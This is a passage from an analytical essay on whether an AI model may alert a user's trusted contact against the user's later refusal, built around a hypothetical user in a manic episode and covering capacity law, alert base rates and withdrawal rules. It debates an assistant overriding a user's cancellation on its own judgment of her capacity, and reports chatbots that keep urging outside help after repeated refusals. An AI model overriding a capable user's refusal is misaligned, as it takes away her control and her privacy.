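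Ana passes three parts of the test because she understands the instruction, remembers giving it and communicates her refusal clearly. Only her ability to use or weigh the information is in doubt. She is weighing it if she writes that she knows how this looks, but that the payments were for a deposit and a removal van. She may not be weighing it if she agrees that three sleepless nights have always been a bad sign but is certain that they can't be one now because she has never felt better.

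The Act also bars anyone from concluding that a person lacks capacity merely from their condition, or from behaviour that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions. So neither Ana's diagnosis nor her bank statement is enough on its own to show that she lacks capacity.

Many clinicians use a slightly different list: understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice. *Appreciation* is the ability to apply to oneself what one understands in general terms, and mania tends to impair it. Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, report that losing capacity in mania is strongly associated with losing appreciation and insight into the illness. In patients on general medical wards, loss of capacity more often involves cognitive abilities such as memory. A manic person can therefore argue quickly and well and still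 lack capacity, which is a problem for an assistant that has little evidence of Ana's capacity except how well she argues.

### How well clinicians apply it

Severe mania is strong evidence of incapacity. Gergel and Owen cite a study in which 97% of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity to decide about treatment. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients* gives a lower figure, 69%, for admissions of people with bipolar disorder. That figure includes admissions without mania, and it covers only the roughly 12% of bipolar admissions in which staff had recorded a capacity assessment, perhaps because they already doubted the patient's capacity.

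A psychiatric diagnosis alone is much weaker evidence of lost capacity. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* describes a review of 37 studies in which a median of 71% of psychiatric patients had the capacity to make treatment decisions. Ana, on her third night and still at home, is somewhere between these groups. All the figures are about treatment. Deciding whether to let someone ring your sister is simpler than deciding whether to take an antipsychotic, so some patients who lack the capacity to decide about the drug would still have the capacity to decide about the call.

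Clinicians who rely on their own impressions do not agree well. In *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent*, Di Fazio, Morena and colleagues (2024) asked five doctors from different specialties to interview 34 outpatients with schizophrenia, without structured questions, and score each of the four abilities from 0 to 100. The doctors' scores varied greatly and correlated little or not at all with a new structured scale, which agreed well with an established one. Some of the disagreement may have been legitimate, because each doctor posed a scenario from their own field. The anaesthetist and the psychiatrist were asking about different decisions, and a patient may well be capable of making one but not the other.

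Structured interviews make judgments of capacity more reliable. Critics of basing mental health law on capacity once argued that judging it is as fraught as judging risk. *Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric inpatients* measured how far two interviewers agreed about the same patients, and Gergel and Owen cite this work as showing very good agreement in settings where mania is common. An assistant should therefore ask the same questions every time and keep the answers. But it could not rely on a score alone. The best-known interview, the MacCAT-T, has no pass mark, and Di Fazio and colleagues note that clinicians have to combine its results with the patient's history and their own observations.

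The assessor need not be a clinician. According to *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide from the mental health charity Mind, friends and family can judge capacity for straightforward daily matters, while harder decisions may need a health professional. A call to a sister is closer to a daily matter. Ana's sister would be a natural assessor, but someone would first have to tell her that Ana's capacity is in question.

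### Danger is a separate question

A system that detects suicidal talk can flag someone who still has capacity and miss Ana, who may have lost capacity without having any thoughts of dying.

*Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) describes a proposal by Matthew Large and Christopher Ryan to let clinicians use coercion only on patients who lack capacity, however high their risk of suicide appears. This rule is clear, but capacity is hard to judge in someone suicidal, because hopelessness, tunnel vision and extreme psychological pain may affect how a person weighs a decision. *The capacity to consent to treatment is altered in suicidal patients* (Olié, Catanzaro and colleagues, 2023) reports on a study of 60 people with depression, 33 of whom had attempted suicide. The study is small, but the conclusion in its title makes it unsafe to assume that a suicidal user has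 the capacity to refuse an alert.

Large and Ryan's rule is appealing partly because nobody can predict suicide well. Teismann and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which 5.5% of patients classed as high-risk died by suicide over about five years, compared with 0.9% of the rest. About 44% of those who died had not been classed as high-risk. Prediction gets worse over shorter periods, because fewer people die in a week than in a year. In a worked example for patients who have just left a psychiatric hospital, Teismann and colleagues estimate about 77 false positives for every correct prediction over a year, and about 660 over a week. AI models that combine thousands of factors have not solved this problem.

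The monitoring behind Trusted Contact has an easier task than forecasting a death, because it only has to detect what a user is expressing now. Teismann and colleagues defend a similar approach for clinicians, which they call severity-based. They compare it to chest pain, which doctors investigate and treat according to how serious it looks, without first predicting who will die. This is a reasonable justification for alerting a friend, but it doesn't settle whether the user is entitled to refuse the alert.

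### What the software looks for

The safety summaries that OpenAI introduced this year are also about danger. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes them as short, factual notes on earlier conversations, kept for a limited time and used only when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's simulations of high-risk cases over several conversations, the summaries improved the rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Those figures measure the safety of ChatGPT's replies, so they don't show how accurate an alert to a contact person would be.

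The method would suit mania, which is easier to recognise over several nights than in one message. But OpenAI limited the work to self-harm and harm to others, and named biology and cyber safety as areas where it might try something similar.

OpenAI does look for mania elsewhere. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and it trained the model to respond more carefully to those signs. Ana might get a better reply at 2 a.m., but her sister would still not be alerted. Even a perfect detector of mania would not establish whether Ana could make this particular decision.

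Outside researchers have also focused on danger. *TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well twelve language models recognised six kinds of crisis: suicidal thoughts, self-harm, acute anxiety, violent thoughts, substance problems and risky behaviour. Most of the models often labelled violent thoughts as no crisis, and those built specifically for mental health tended to underestimate severity. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better. But none of the six categories covers incapacity, and Ana's spending would count only as risky behaviour.

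*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that comes closer to what a psychiatrist does. One AI agent interviews a person by text for up to 16 exchanges, and another proposes diagnoses from the transcript. With 81 simulated patients, the system's first choice was exactly right 60.5% of the time, compared with 51.9% for the same model without the special tools and instructions. The researchers also ran 101 interviews with human volunteers, about half of them with the new system, which agreed with two psychologists 79.6% of the time on whether the conversation supported any diagnosis.

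This is respectable for a short text chat. But Ana already has a diagnosis, and the study did not test whether a model can judge capacity. Its volunteers had also agreed to answer questions, while Ana wants the assistant to leave her alone. The study also notes that text hides a person's appearance, movements and voice, which would probably tell a psychiatrist a good deal about her within a minute.

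### Four triggers, tried on Ana

Warning signs that the user wrote down come from the person who knows them best. Gergel and Owen describe P, a 48-year-old former electrician with about twenty hospital admissions, whose signs include fast speech, irritability, going travelling and talking about philosophical questions. For nearly everyone else, an interest in philosophy isn't a symptom, so no general detector would treat it as one.

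The weakness of written signs is that they overlap with ordinary behaviour. Gergel and Owen give the example of a Dutch directive that authorised six weeks of compulsory detention and treatment for a woman with bipolar disorder if she showed two of eight signs. The signs included unusual spending, buying presents and inviting people to dinner, so ordinary behaviour in December might have been enough. Gergel and Owen object that the Dutch model seems to go straight from signs to treatment without an assessment of whether the patient has lost capacity. They propose instead that the clinical team offer treatment when the signs appear and, if the patient refuses, immediately assess the patient's capacity, taking the signs into account.

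Ana's two signs would detect a crisis on her third night, but they would also appear if she were moving house. The measurements are also rough. A phone can only infer sleep from movement and use, so a flat battery may be mistaken for a good night's sleep. Anyone with her phone and bank card could also produce both signs on purpose.

A classifier that reads conversations doesn't need a list of warning signs, so it could help someone in a first episode who doesn't know their signs yet. It might detect that Ana's messages have become longer and more frequent and are now mostly about a business she thought of on Tuesday. But a novelist close to a deadline could show much the same pattern. The classifier would also miss everything Ana does elsewhere, which might include spending the night on shopping sites and the phone. A classifier is also harder to consent to, because Ana can't inspect what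 triggers it the way she can read her own two signs.

Some smartwatches use a third kind of trigger. After a hard fall or a car crash, the watch prompts the wearer to confirm that they are all right and calls for help if nobody responds. Silence is good evidence because an unconscious person cannot communicate, and the ability to communicate is one of the four parts of the capacity test. An assistant could use the same method with someone who has written about an overdose and then stopped replying. It would fail with Ana, who answers within seconds that she is fine. If she finally fell asleep at five, her silence might set off the alert when she least needed it.

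The remaining option is to have a second person confirm that something is wrong. P's family recognise his early symptoms and often report them to his team, so relatives can be good at this. Ana's sister would know within a minute on the phone whether Ana was manic or moving house. But asking her to confirm it would reveal most of what the message would have revealed. Ana could avoid this by naming someone who already knows, such as a flatmate or a community nurse, though the nurse will probably be asleep. Gergel and Owen also warn that a relative with a formal role may become the target of the patient's manic thinking, which can put extreme pressure on the relationship.

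A provider's own reviewers, like the ones who check every Trusted Contact alert, avoid both problems because they work at night and have no relationship with Ana to damage. But they have never met her, and can compare her messages only with other people's.

The best arrangement for Ana would combine several triggers. If the signs she had listed in writing appeared, the system would first ask her about them, which would show whether the house move explained them. It would involve another person only if her answer did not settle the question.

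### How many alerts would be right

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when what it is meant to detect is rare. The calculation below illustrates this with invented detection and error rates. Its only real figure is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warned that this number might change materially as its methods improved.

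Suppose a million people have enrolled in an alert scheme and 1,500 of them show explicit signs in a given week. The software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then pass on 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones.

| Stage | Users with explicit signs | Other users | Share that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 1,500 | 998,500 | – |
| Flagged by the software | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
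| Passed on by reviewers | 1,215 | 499 | 71% |

Although the software wrongly flags only one in a hundred people without explicit signs, there are so many of them that false flags outnumber true ones by seven to one. Review turns this nearly useless signal into a fairly good one, but it requires reading 11,335 conversations a week, and 285 people with explicit signs still go unreported because the software or the reviewers missed them. The 499 false notices a week add up to about 26,000 a year. If each went to a different user, one enrolled user in 38 would get one, though in practice some people would probably get several.

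The share of flags that are right depends heavily on who enrols. People who choose a suicide alert are probably at higher risk than the average user. If explicit signs were ten times as common among them, about 58% of flags would be right before any review and 96% afterwards. For a scheme that looked for mania in the general population, using OpenAI's 0.07% as the rate of signs, the shares would be 6% and 53%. They would be much higher in a scheme only for people who have had manic episodes.

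OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the conversations that matter. It compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Teismann and colleagues quote a more extreme example. If everyone in the United States took a suicide screening test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, only about 1.3% of the positive results would be correct.

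Reviewers may also catch fewer than the 95% of the software's mistakes assumed in the sum, since a bleak joke that fools the software may fool a tired reviewer too. OpenAI's October report gives some idea of how much experts differ. When clinicians rated whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed 71–77% of the time. That is less impressive than it first looks, because two raters who each approved half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time. The clinicians were also judging the model's replies, so the figure doesn't measure agreement about whether users were in danger, still less about whether they had capacity.

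"Right" in the table means only that the user showed explicit signs. It doesn't mean that the user lacked capacity, would have died without the alert or would be glad it was sent.

### When to send the message

Whether a 12% or a 71% chance of being right is good enough depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let *F* be the harm from a false alarm, *M* the harm from a missed crisis, and *p* the probability that the user is in the kind of crisis they had in mind when they consented.

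If the assistant sends the message, it makes a mistake only when there is no crisis, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it sends nothing, it makes a mistake only when there is one, and the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Sending is the better choice when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed crisis is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the assistant should send the message whenever the probability of a crisis is above 10%. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The law's balance of probabilities standard uses the same 50% threshold, so it in effect treats the two kinds of mistake about capacity as equally serious.

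In the illustration, sending a notice for every unreviewed flag would make sense only if a missed crisis were more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm. After review, sending the notices would make sense even if a missed crisis were only half as bad as a false alarm.

*M* is easy to overestimate. It should include only the harm that the message would have prevented, which is close to nothing if Ana's sister is asleep with her phone off, however disastrous the night turns out to be. Even a correct alert takes away some of Ana's privacy, and that loss also has to be subtracted from *M*. *F* tends to grow, because after a third needless call her sister may stop taking the messages seriously.

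The formula does not protect a refusal. If *M* were large enough, the formula would justify messaging the sister of someone who had said no and was probably capable of deciding. Ana's objection should therefore do more than raise *F*. It should also stop the assistant from acting unless it is more likely than not that she lacks capacity, however large *M* is. The only plausible exception is imminent danger to life.

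Another objection is that nobody can estimate *p* reliably. Teismann and colleagues describe a precautionary principle under which a clinician acts on a plausible and serious threat that nobody can quantify, because doing nothing would be unacceptable. They call this a value judgement, and say the same of Large and Ryan's view that autonomy comes first. The formula can't replace such judgements, but it can make them explicit. A company that sent a notice for every flag in the illustration would be assuming that one missed crisis is worse than seven needless alarms. It could then ask its users whether they agree.

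### Who should set the costs

The user should set the thresholds for judging a loss of capacity, within limits, because the user bears most of the harm if the system acts needlessly or fails to act. A needless call to their mother would mildly embarrass one user, but it could lead to months of supervision for another whose mother reads every bad mood as a relapse. A provider can't know which is true of a user unless it asks.

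Few people could give a value for *M*, but they could say how many needless messages they would accept to avoid one missed episode. If Ana would accept four, she is treating a missed episode as four times as bad as a false alarm, and her threshold is 1 in 5, or 20%. Her sister should also have a say, because the messages wake her up. If her sister could cope with only one false alarm for every real alarm, they would have to agree on a threshold between 20% and 50%.

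The provider's own losses should not go into the formula. A missed suicide can bring a lawsuit and bad publicity, while a needless message usually brings a complaint at most, so a company that counted its own losses would send too many alerts. Counting reviewers' wages would push it toward sending fewer. The provider should tell users its actual error rates, because nobody can choose a sensible threshold without them. Legislators would be better placed than either the user or the company to set the threshold for contact that users have not agreed to, such as a call to the police.

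OpenAI chose a single threshold for Trusted Contact. This is easier to run and explain than letting each user set one, and a user in distress may not want to answer questions about trade-offs. But a choice between "only if it looks very serious" and "if in doubt, tell her" would give people most of the benefit of setting their own threshold without any arithmetic.

### Early in an episode

A message does the most good on Ana's first or second bad night, but the evidence is also weakest then, because many people sleep badly two nights in a row and buy something expensive without being in a crisis.

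Loss of capacity is hardest to show early in a manic episode. Gergel and Owen write that people usually lose capacity gradually, so it is hard to say when they lost it, and that early mania can look quite coherent. When P's family raise the alarm, he resists treatment and seems in control, and his team usually finds that he does not yet meet the criteria for compulsory care. During one episode, his flat was stripped of everything, including the bed.

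Gergel and Owen would judge a person's capacity partly by comparing their present reasoning with their past values. P's reasoning on a given evening may be consistent but conflict with what he has cared about for years, which his directive would record. An assistant with a long history of Ana's messages could make the same comparison, perhaps better than a doctor who has just met her. But a sharp change is only evidence of lost capacity, because some people who tell a chatbot late at night that they are leaving a job or a marriage have good reasons.

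For a step as small as messaging her sister, the assistant could also ask Ana early. On the second night, it could show her what she wrote and ask whether to send the message. If she agrees, it has her current consent and doesn't need to judge her capacity. If she says no and explains about the removal van, it should accept that, and it can compare her explanation with what she writes later. If the payments keep growing and by the third night she can no longer see that her own warning signs apply to her, the case that she has lost capacity is much stronger than any single conversation could make it.

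Nobody seems to have tried this with real users, and someone in early mania might well give a convincing answer every night for a week. Asking early also reminds Ana that the arrangement exists while she still has time to switch it off.

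## How consent can be withdrawn

If Ana can cancel her instruction at any moment, she will cancel it at 2 a.m. on exactly the kind of night she made it for. But if she can't cancel it, she can't stop the assistant from sending a message it shouldn't send when it has mistaken a house move for mania. Every rule about withdrawal reduces one of these risks by increasing the other, though some rules balance them better than others.

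### When refusing counts as a symptom

Ana's sister might say that Ana always insists she is fine when she is manic, so her insisting tonight proves that she is manic. On that reasoning, nothing Ana writes could stop the message, because the assistant would send it if she agreed and would take any objection as proof that she is too ill to stop it.

The reasoning is circular, and a refusal is also weaker evidence of mania than it seems. It suggests mania only if Ana is more likely to refuse when manic than when well. Suppose her two signs have appeared and there is a 50% chance that she is manic. She would refuse the message 80% of the time if manic, and 95% of the time if she were well, packing boxes, and knew the alarm was false. In 1,000 such nights, she would refuse 400 times while manic and 475 times while well, so a refusal lowers the chance of mania to 46%. These numbers are invented,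 and with others a refusal would raise the chance. But it will seldom change the odds much, because nearly everyone wants to stop a message they think is needless.

The way Ana refuses may be more informative. If she accuses her sister of jealousy only when manic, she could list that among her signs of mania.

Someone who has recovered can also be unable to withdraw consent if their refusal is taken as a sign of illness. The patients, relatives and professionals whom Potthoff and colleagues interviewed expected mistakes about capacity both when a self-binding directive should take effect and when the patient later wants to revoke it. They proposed that the treating psychiatrist and an independent one should both assess the patient. This helps only if the second psychiatrist considers something other than the refusal, since two doctors who both read refusal as illness will agree and may both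 be wrong.

### Withdrawal at any time

If Ana removed her sister as her Trusted Contact at 2 a.m. and regretted it at breakfast, her sister would have to accept a new invitation to be reinstated.

Ana's sister would also get a note about the removal. OpenAI tells contacts that such a note can mean the user removed them or they were not eligible, for instance because of their age. If her sister knows Ana's history and the note arrives in the middle of the night, she might well call anyway.

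OpenAI has not publicly explained what happens if a user removes their contact after the warning but before the notice is sent. The user has time to do this because human reviewers start only after the warning, and OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour. OpenAI promises in its launch announcement that users can "always" remove their contact, and its help pages give the steps, but neither source covers removal during a review. Removing the contact probably stops the notice, because OpenAI records whether each contact is still active, but a notice that a reviewer has already approved might still be sent.

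The warning may itself prompt the removal. A user who has decided to die and reads that their brother may be told has a reason to remove him as a contact. OpenAI could let every removal stop the notice, which would keep its promise but make the warning a reminder to switch off the protection. Or it could delay any removal made after the warning until the review ends, which would bind the user for about an hour. Either policy is defensible if users know about it when they sign up.

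### Withdrawal only with capacity

Under a self-binding directive, patients can revoke their consent only while they have decision-making capacity. The Washington State Legislature's *Mental Health Advance Directives* (2023) makes this restriction optional by requiring every psychiatric directive to state whether the signer wants to be able to revoke it while incapacitated. The legislature offered this choice because people with psychiatric disorders differ in what they want.

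Someone who gives up this power is still hard to overrule. Only a court or a pair of professionals can declare that the person lacks capacity. One of the two professionals must have psychiatric or psychological training, and at least one must examine the person. Incapacity is defined in terms of understanding and communicating, so saying no is not enough to establish it. A professional who asks for an assessment must promptly tell the person, who can ask for a court to decide instead. A directive also cannot authorise more than 14 days in hospital in any 21-day period, which limits the harm if the finding of incapacity is wrong.

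In Washington, a person with capacity who refuses something in their directive waives that provision, but the directive stays in force unless they also revoke it. Ana's arrangement could work the same way, so that "Not tonight, I'm moving house" would stop one message and "cancel this" would end the arrangement. Trusted Contact only lets users remove their contact, so a user who wants to prevent one false alarm has to give up the protection altogether.

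The Washington law binds doctors, hospitals and people the patient has appointed to make decisions for them, and doesn't mention software companies. It would also be hard to apply to Ana at 2 a.m., because no professional is there to examine her. If her assistant presumes she has capacity until two professionals have examined her, her cancellation stands until at least morning, so in effect she can cancel at any time. If the assistant decides alone whether she has capacity, she loses the examination by two professionals that makes the Washington rule tolerable.

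The Dutch courts have had trouble acting fast enough even for compulsory treatment. A nurse practitioner told van Melle and colleagues about a patient whose authorisation should have come within three days but came late, even though everyone, including the court, agreed that it was urgent. Members of the research team have proposed that a person the patient trusts and the treating psychiatrist apply together, and that a judge hear the patient and decide within 24 hours. That would be quick for a court, but Ana's third night would already be over, and a court would not hold a hearing about a single text message.

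Assessors can also fail to notice that a patient is becoming unwell. One Dutch patient's sister rang the clinical team and told them things were going badly. They replied that they had seen the patient the day before and nothing was wrong. Within a few weeks it was clear that the sister had been right. If the patient had asked to revoke the directive on the day she rang, the team would presumably have allowed it.

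### Withdrawal after a delay

A waiting period avoids the need to judge a person's state of mind when they withdraw consent. GAMSTOP, a British scheme that blocks people from gambling websites at their own request, has them choose a minimum period of six months, one year or five years when they register, and will not lift the block early. According to GAMSTOP's *My exclusion has expired. How do I remove it?*, the block then stays in place for another seven years unless the person has it removed. To do that, they have to get a code from their online account and phone between 10 a.m. and 8 p.m., so they can't remove the block in the middle of the night. GAMSTOP then waits at least 24 hours, in case they change their mind.

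Five US states have passed laws that let people add themselves to a list of people gun dealers may not sell to. The laws are known as Donna's Law, after Donna Nathan, a New Orleans woman who died by gun suicide in 2018 and whose daughter, Katrina Brees, campaigned for them (KUNC, *Colorado’s ‘do not sell’ firearms registry on pace to go live*, 2026). The states set very different waiting periods for removal from the list.

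Three of them make people wait after they ask to leave. Virginia does not remove anyone until 21 days after it receives the request, under the Code of Virginia's *Voluntary enrollment and removal* (2020). Delaware waits at least 30 days, according to *Del. Code tit. 11 § 9802*. In Colorado, where the list was due to open by the end of 2026, *Senate Bill 25-034* keeps the restriction in force for 30 days after the state accepts the request.

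Utah and Washington put most of the waiting at the start. The Utah Department of Public Safety's *Voluntary Temporary Firearms Restriction* (2023) describes a 180-day list, which people can ask to leave after 30 days, and an indefinite list, which they can ask to leave after 90. Utah removes them three business days after they ask. According to the Washington State Legislature's *Voluntary waiver of firearm rights*, people must wait seven days after joining before they can ask to leave, and the state then has up to seven days to remove them. Someone who joined a year ago could therefore be off the Washington list almost immediately after asking.

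An initial lock on withdrawal suits people who sign up during a bad week and might change their mind the next day. Ana needs a waiting period after she asks to withdraw, because months may pass between the calm afternoon when she gives consent and her next episode.

But the gun and gambling schemes use delay to stop something from happening. A hunter who is well when Virginia makes him wait can still buy his rifle three weeks later. If Ana's cancellation is delayed, her message goes out in the meantime and she can't take it back. Once the trigger has occurred, even a 24-hour wait amounts to having no right to cancel.

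Delaying a withdrawal of consent works better before the trigger than after it. Suppose Ana cancels on a Tuesday, when she has slept badly once and feels she has outgrown her illness. With a 21-day wait, the arrangement would still be in force on her third sleepless night. A 24-hour wait would be far too short, because mania usually lasts much longer.

### Withdrawal with a second person's knowledge or agreement

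People who join Washington's firearms list can name a relative, a mental health or substance use professional, or someone else for the state to notify if they try to buy a gun or ask to leave the list. Colorado notifies the signer's named contacts within 24 hours of a request to leave. The restriction then lasts another 30 days, so the contacts have about a month to call and ask what is going on. In Washington, contacts may have much less time because the removal can follow soon after the notice.

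Neither state lets the named person block the request. A stricter rule would require that person's agreement, as in Parfit's story of the young Russian who could take back his land only with his wife's consent.

Ana's sister cannot easily be the second person, because she would learn from the cancellation much of what she would have learned from the alert. Ana would again need someone who already knows about her illness, perhaps a friend who goes to bed late. If the friend must agree to the cancellation, Ana also has to decide beforehand what happens if the friend doesn't answer.

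### The 2 a.m. cancellation under each rule

The table assumes that Ana's two signs have already appeared and that the assistant is about to write to her sister when she cancels.

| Rule | If Ana is manic | If Ana is well and moving house |
|---|---|---|
| At any time | No message, and the spending continues | No message, which is right |
| Only with capacity | The message goes, if someone can establish in time that she lacks capacity | No message, unless someone wrongly decides that she lacks capacity |
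| After a delay | The message goes | The message goes needlessly |
| A friend is told | No message, but the friend may ring her | No message, and she tells the friend about the van |
| A friend must agree | The message goes, unless she persuades the friend | No message, if the friend answers and believes her |

Immediate withdrawal and delay both ignore Ana's condition, so each gives the right result in one column and the wrong result in the other. The remaining rules can distinguish mania from a house move, but only when someone is awake to judge which it is.

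When the action is a single text message, telling a friend is probably the best choice for Ana. If she is manic, someone who knows her learns that she has cancelled, and if she is well, she only has to have a short conversation. This would not suit someone who has no such friend, or who would find a friend's call as intrusive as a sister's. Providers should therefore offer the same choice Washington gives people who sign a psychiatric directive, by asking at sign-up, "If you later tell us not to send this, should we listen?" If the user doesn't answer, the provider should assume yes, since nobody should discover during a crisis that they have given up the right to cancel.

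### What chatbots do when users say no

If an assistant has no fixed rule for withdrawal, its response to a refusal depends on the model, and current models differ widely. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 chatbots from eight companies in September for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. In each of 2,550 scripted conversations, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

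All the chatbots recommended outside help, nearly always in their first reply. How long they kept recommending it after users refused depended far more on the chatbot than on how serious the disclosure was. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash was usually still recommending it after the tenth. On average, the chatbots persisted through only about 1.3 more refusals with users who had expressed an intention to act than with those who had expressed a passive wish to be dead.

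After a refusal, nearly every reply from the four Claude models still included a question about the user's safety, but the replies rarely mentioned outside help again. Replies from Gemini 3.7 Flash hardly ever included a question about safety once the subject had changed.

The simulated users were refusing a suggestion, whereas Ana is cancelling her own instruction. The researchers also tested the models without the instructions and safety layers that companies add to their apps, and real people would explain themselves more than the simulated users did. Even so, a provider would be unwise to let a model decide through conversation whether a cancellation takes effect, because the same words might end the arrangement on one assistant and start a long argument on another. The provider should write the cancellation rule into the software, where the user can read it beforehand.

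Models could do more to find out why someone refuses. Of the 8,818 replies that urged users to seek outside help, only 2% asked what was stopping them. Ana's answer to that kind of question would show whether she is moving house or having a manic episode.

### The European rule

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes a binding arrangement difficult. Under Article 7(3), people who have consented to the use of their personal data can withdraw that consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal does not make earlier uses of the data unlawful, so a company would not be in breach merely because it had sent a notice the day before the person withdrew.

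Trusted Contact would easily pass this test because removing a contact takes less effort than adding one, but a 21-day wait to withdraw would fail it. A company could add the same wait to enrolment, but the user would still be unable to withdraw "at any time".

A rule that let users withdraw consent only while they have capacity is harder to assess. A provider could argue that a withdrawal by someone who lacks capacity is invalid, just as their consent might be. The GDPR sets no capacity test for adults who want to withdraw, so the argument would depend on national law. The provider would also have to show that the user lacked capacity at the time, which the assistant can't judge with any confidence.

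The GDPR lets companies use some personal data without consent, for example when they have "legitimate interests" in doing so. Those interests are not enough to justify an alert about mania or suicide, because it discloses health information, which the GDPR protects more strictly. An exception allows the use of health information to protect someone's vital interests when they are physically or legally incapable of consenting. It might cover an unconscious user who has taken an overdose, but it is very unlikely to cover Ana's shopping.

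A self-binding alert in the EU would therefore probably need its own law, as the Dutch directives have. Without one, the safest course for a company is to let users cancel whenever they want, and perhaps to notify a friend the user has approved.

### Expiry and renewal

Ana's instruction has no end date. It might still be in force in five years, when she might have new warning signs and no longer be speaking to her sister. Van Melle and colleagues interviewed a patient who added lessons from each episode to the directive, including which drugs to use and which to avoid.

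Existing schemes differ on what happens when someone does nothing. Utah's 180-day firearm restriction ends unless the person asks to extend it, and the state writes to them during the last 30 days. GAMSTOP's gambling block continues, and its page *How will I know when my exclusion period has expired?* warns that the service will not contact people when their minimum period ends. People who choose automatic renewal get up to four more five-year periods, for a maximum of 25 years in all, and can turn renewal off only in the last six months of each period.

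OpenAI mentions no end date for a contact who has accepted. This is fairly harmless while the user can remove the contact at any time, and the main risk is that the user forgets to do so. An alert might then go to a former partner whom the user named three years earlier and would no longer choose. Under Washington's psychiatric directives, a spouse's authority to decide for the patient ends as soon as either of them files for divorce. A chatbot provider won't hear about the divorce unless the user mentions it, so it should ask once a year whether the contact is still the right person.

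The effect of an unanswered reminder should depend on whether users can cancel freely. If they can, silence is a poor reason to remove their protection. If they have bound themselves, the arrangement should lapse unless they renew it, because they may have changed their mind long ago without saying so.

An end date can also fall in the middle of an episode. In Washington, a directive that would have expired while the person is incapacitated stays in force until they recover, unless they kept the right to revoke it and have used that right. More simply, Ana's assistant could ask her to renew on several days, starting two months before the end date, so that she has a good chance of being well on at least one of them.

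### When the contact person or the provider changes things

Ana's sister may also want to give up her role. In Washington, a person appointed to decide for a patient can resign at any time by writing to the patient and any professionals treating them, and the resignation normally takes effect when they receive it. Contacts have much the same freedom under Trusted Contact, according to its launch announcement. But OpenAI may take a week to remove them, and during that time they might presumably still get an alert about someone they no longer feel able to help.

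A contact person can accept the role with a few taps but has to write to support staff to leave it. If OpenAI relied on the contact's consent to use their data, this would be hard to reconcile with the European rule that consent must be as easy to withdraw as to give. OpenAI instead relies mainly on its legitimate interests, which gives the contact a right to object rather than a right to withdraw consent. That may satisfy the law, but a "Remove me" link in every message would be kinder. When a contact resigns, the user also has nobody until someone else accepts, and a reserve contact would solve this.

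The provider can change the arrangement too. OpenAI requires a new acceptance when a user corrects a phone number, but it doesn't describe one for its own changes, such as adding mania to the trigger or passing on more of what the user wrote. A user who agreed to a brief notice about suicide has not agreed to either change, so the provider should ask again before it widens the trigger or the mandate. It doesn't need new consent to narrow them or close the feature, but it should give people enough warning to arrange something else.

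A new model version can change how an assistant behaves without changing the terms the user agreed to. Nepal and colleagues compared five chatbots with their previous versions, and in every case the newer version gave up recommending outside help sooner. In the two OpenAI pairs, persistence fell by about half. Someone who has tested how an assistant responds to a refusal might therefore get a different response after an update, even if no setting has changed. Before replacing a model, a provider that lets people plan for a crisis should test how the new one handles a cancellation and tell users if the result has changed.

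## What authority an AI system can hold

Ana can only withdraw authority that somebody holds, and it is unclear who holds the authority she gave. If she had asked a neighbour to ring her sister, courts could apply long-established rules about people who act for others, but those rules don't apply well to software.

### Agency, and why it used to end with capacity

An *agency* arises when two people, the *principal* and the *agent*, agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. This definition comes from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), part of an influential summary of American common law. The agent must be loyal, stay within the authority given and obey lawful instructions.

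That authority can cover steps the principal never mentioned. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant who has to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. and picks the most expensive courier. The assistant probably had authority to do so, because a reasonable person with the same instructions could have believed the boss would approve.

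A principal who has lost capacity cannot supervise an agent, and at common law the loss ended the agent's authority. Under the Institute's previous Restatement, incapacity had the same effect as the principal's death for as long as it lasted, according to *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?* Under that rule, Ana's neighbour would lose the authority to ring her sister whenever Ana was too ill to decide, which is when she wants the call made.

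The American Law Institute has since softened the rule so that authority ends only when the agent has notice that the loss of capacity is permanent or that a court has confirmed it. A manic episode rarely leads to either, so the neighbour could probably still ring. State law can be stricter. California's code, as FindLaw reproduces it, still lists the principal's incapacity to contract among the events that end an agency.

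### Durable powers of attorney

The old rule made a power of attorney, a document that appoints an agent, useless to anyone planning for dementia or a stroke. In 1954 Virginia became the first state to let the agent's authority continue after the person lost capacity, if the document said so. Such *durable* powers spread after uniform model laws of 1969 and 1979. By 2009 every state had a statute on them (Hook and Johnson, *The Virginia Uniform Power of Attorney Act*). Under the 2006 model law, a power is durable unless the document says otherwise.

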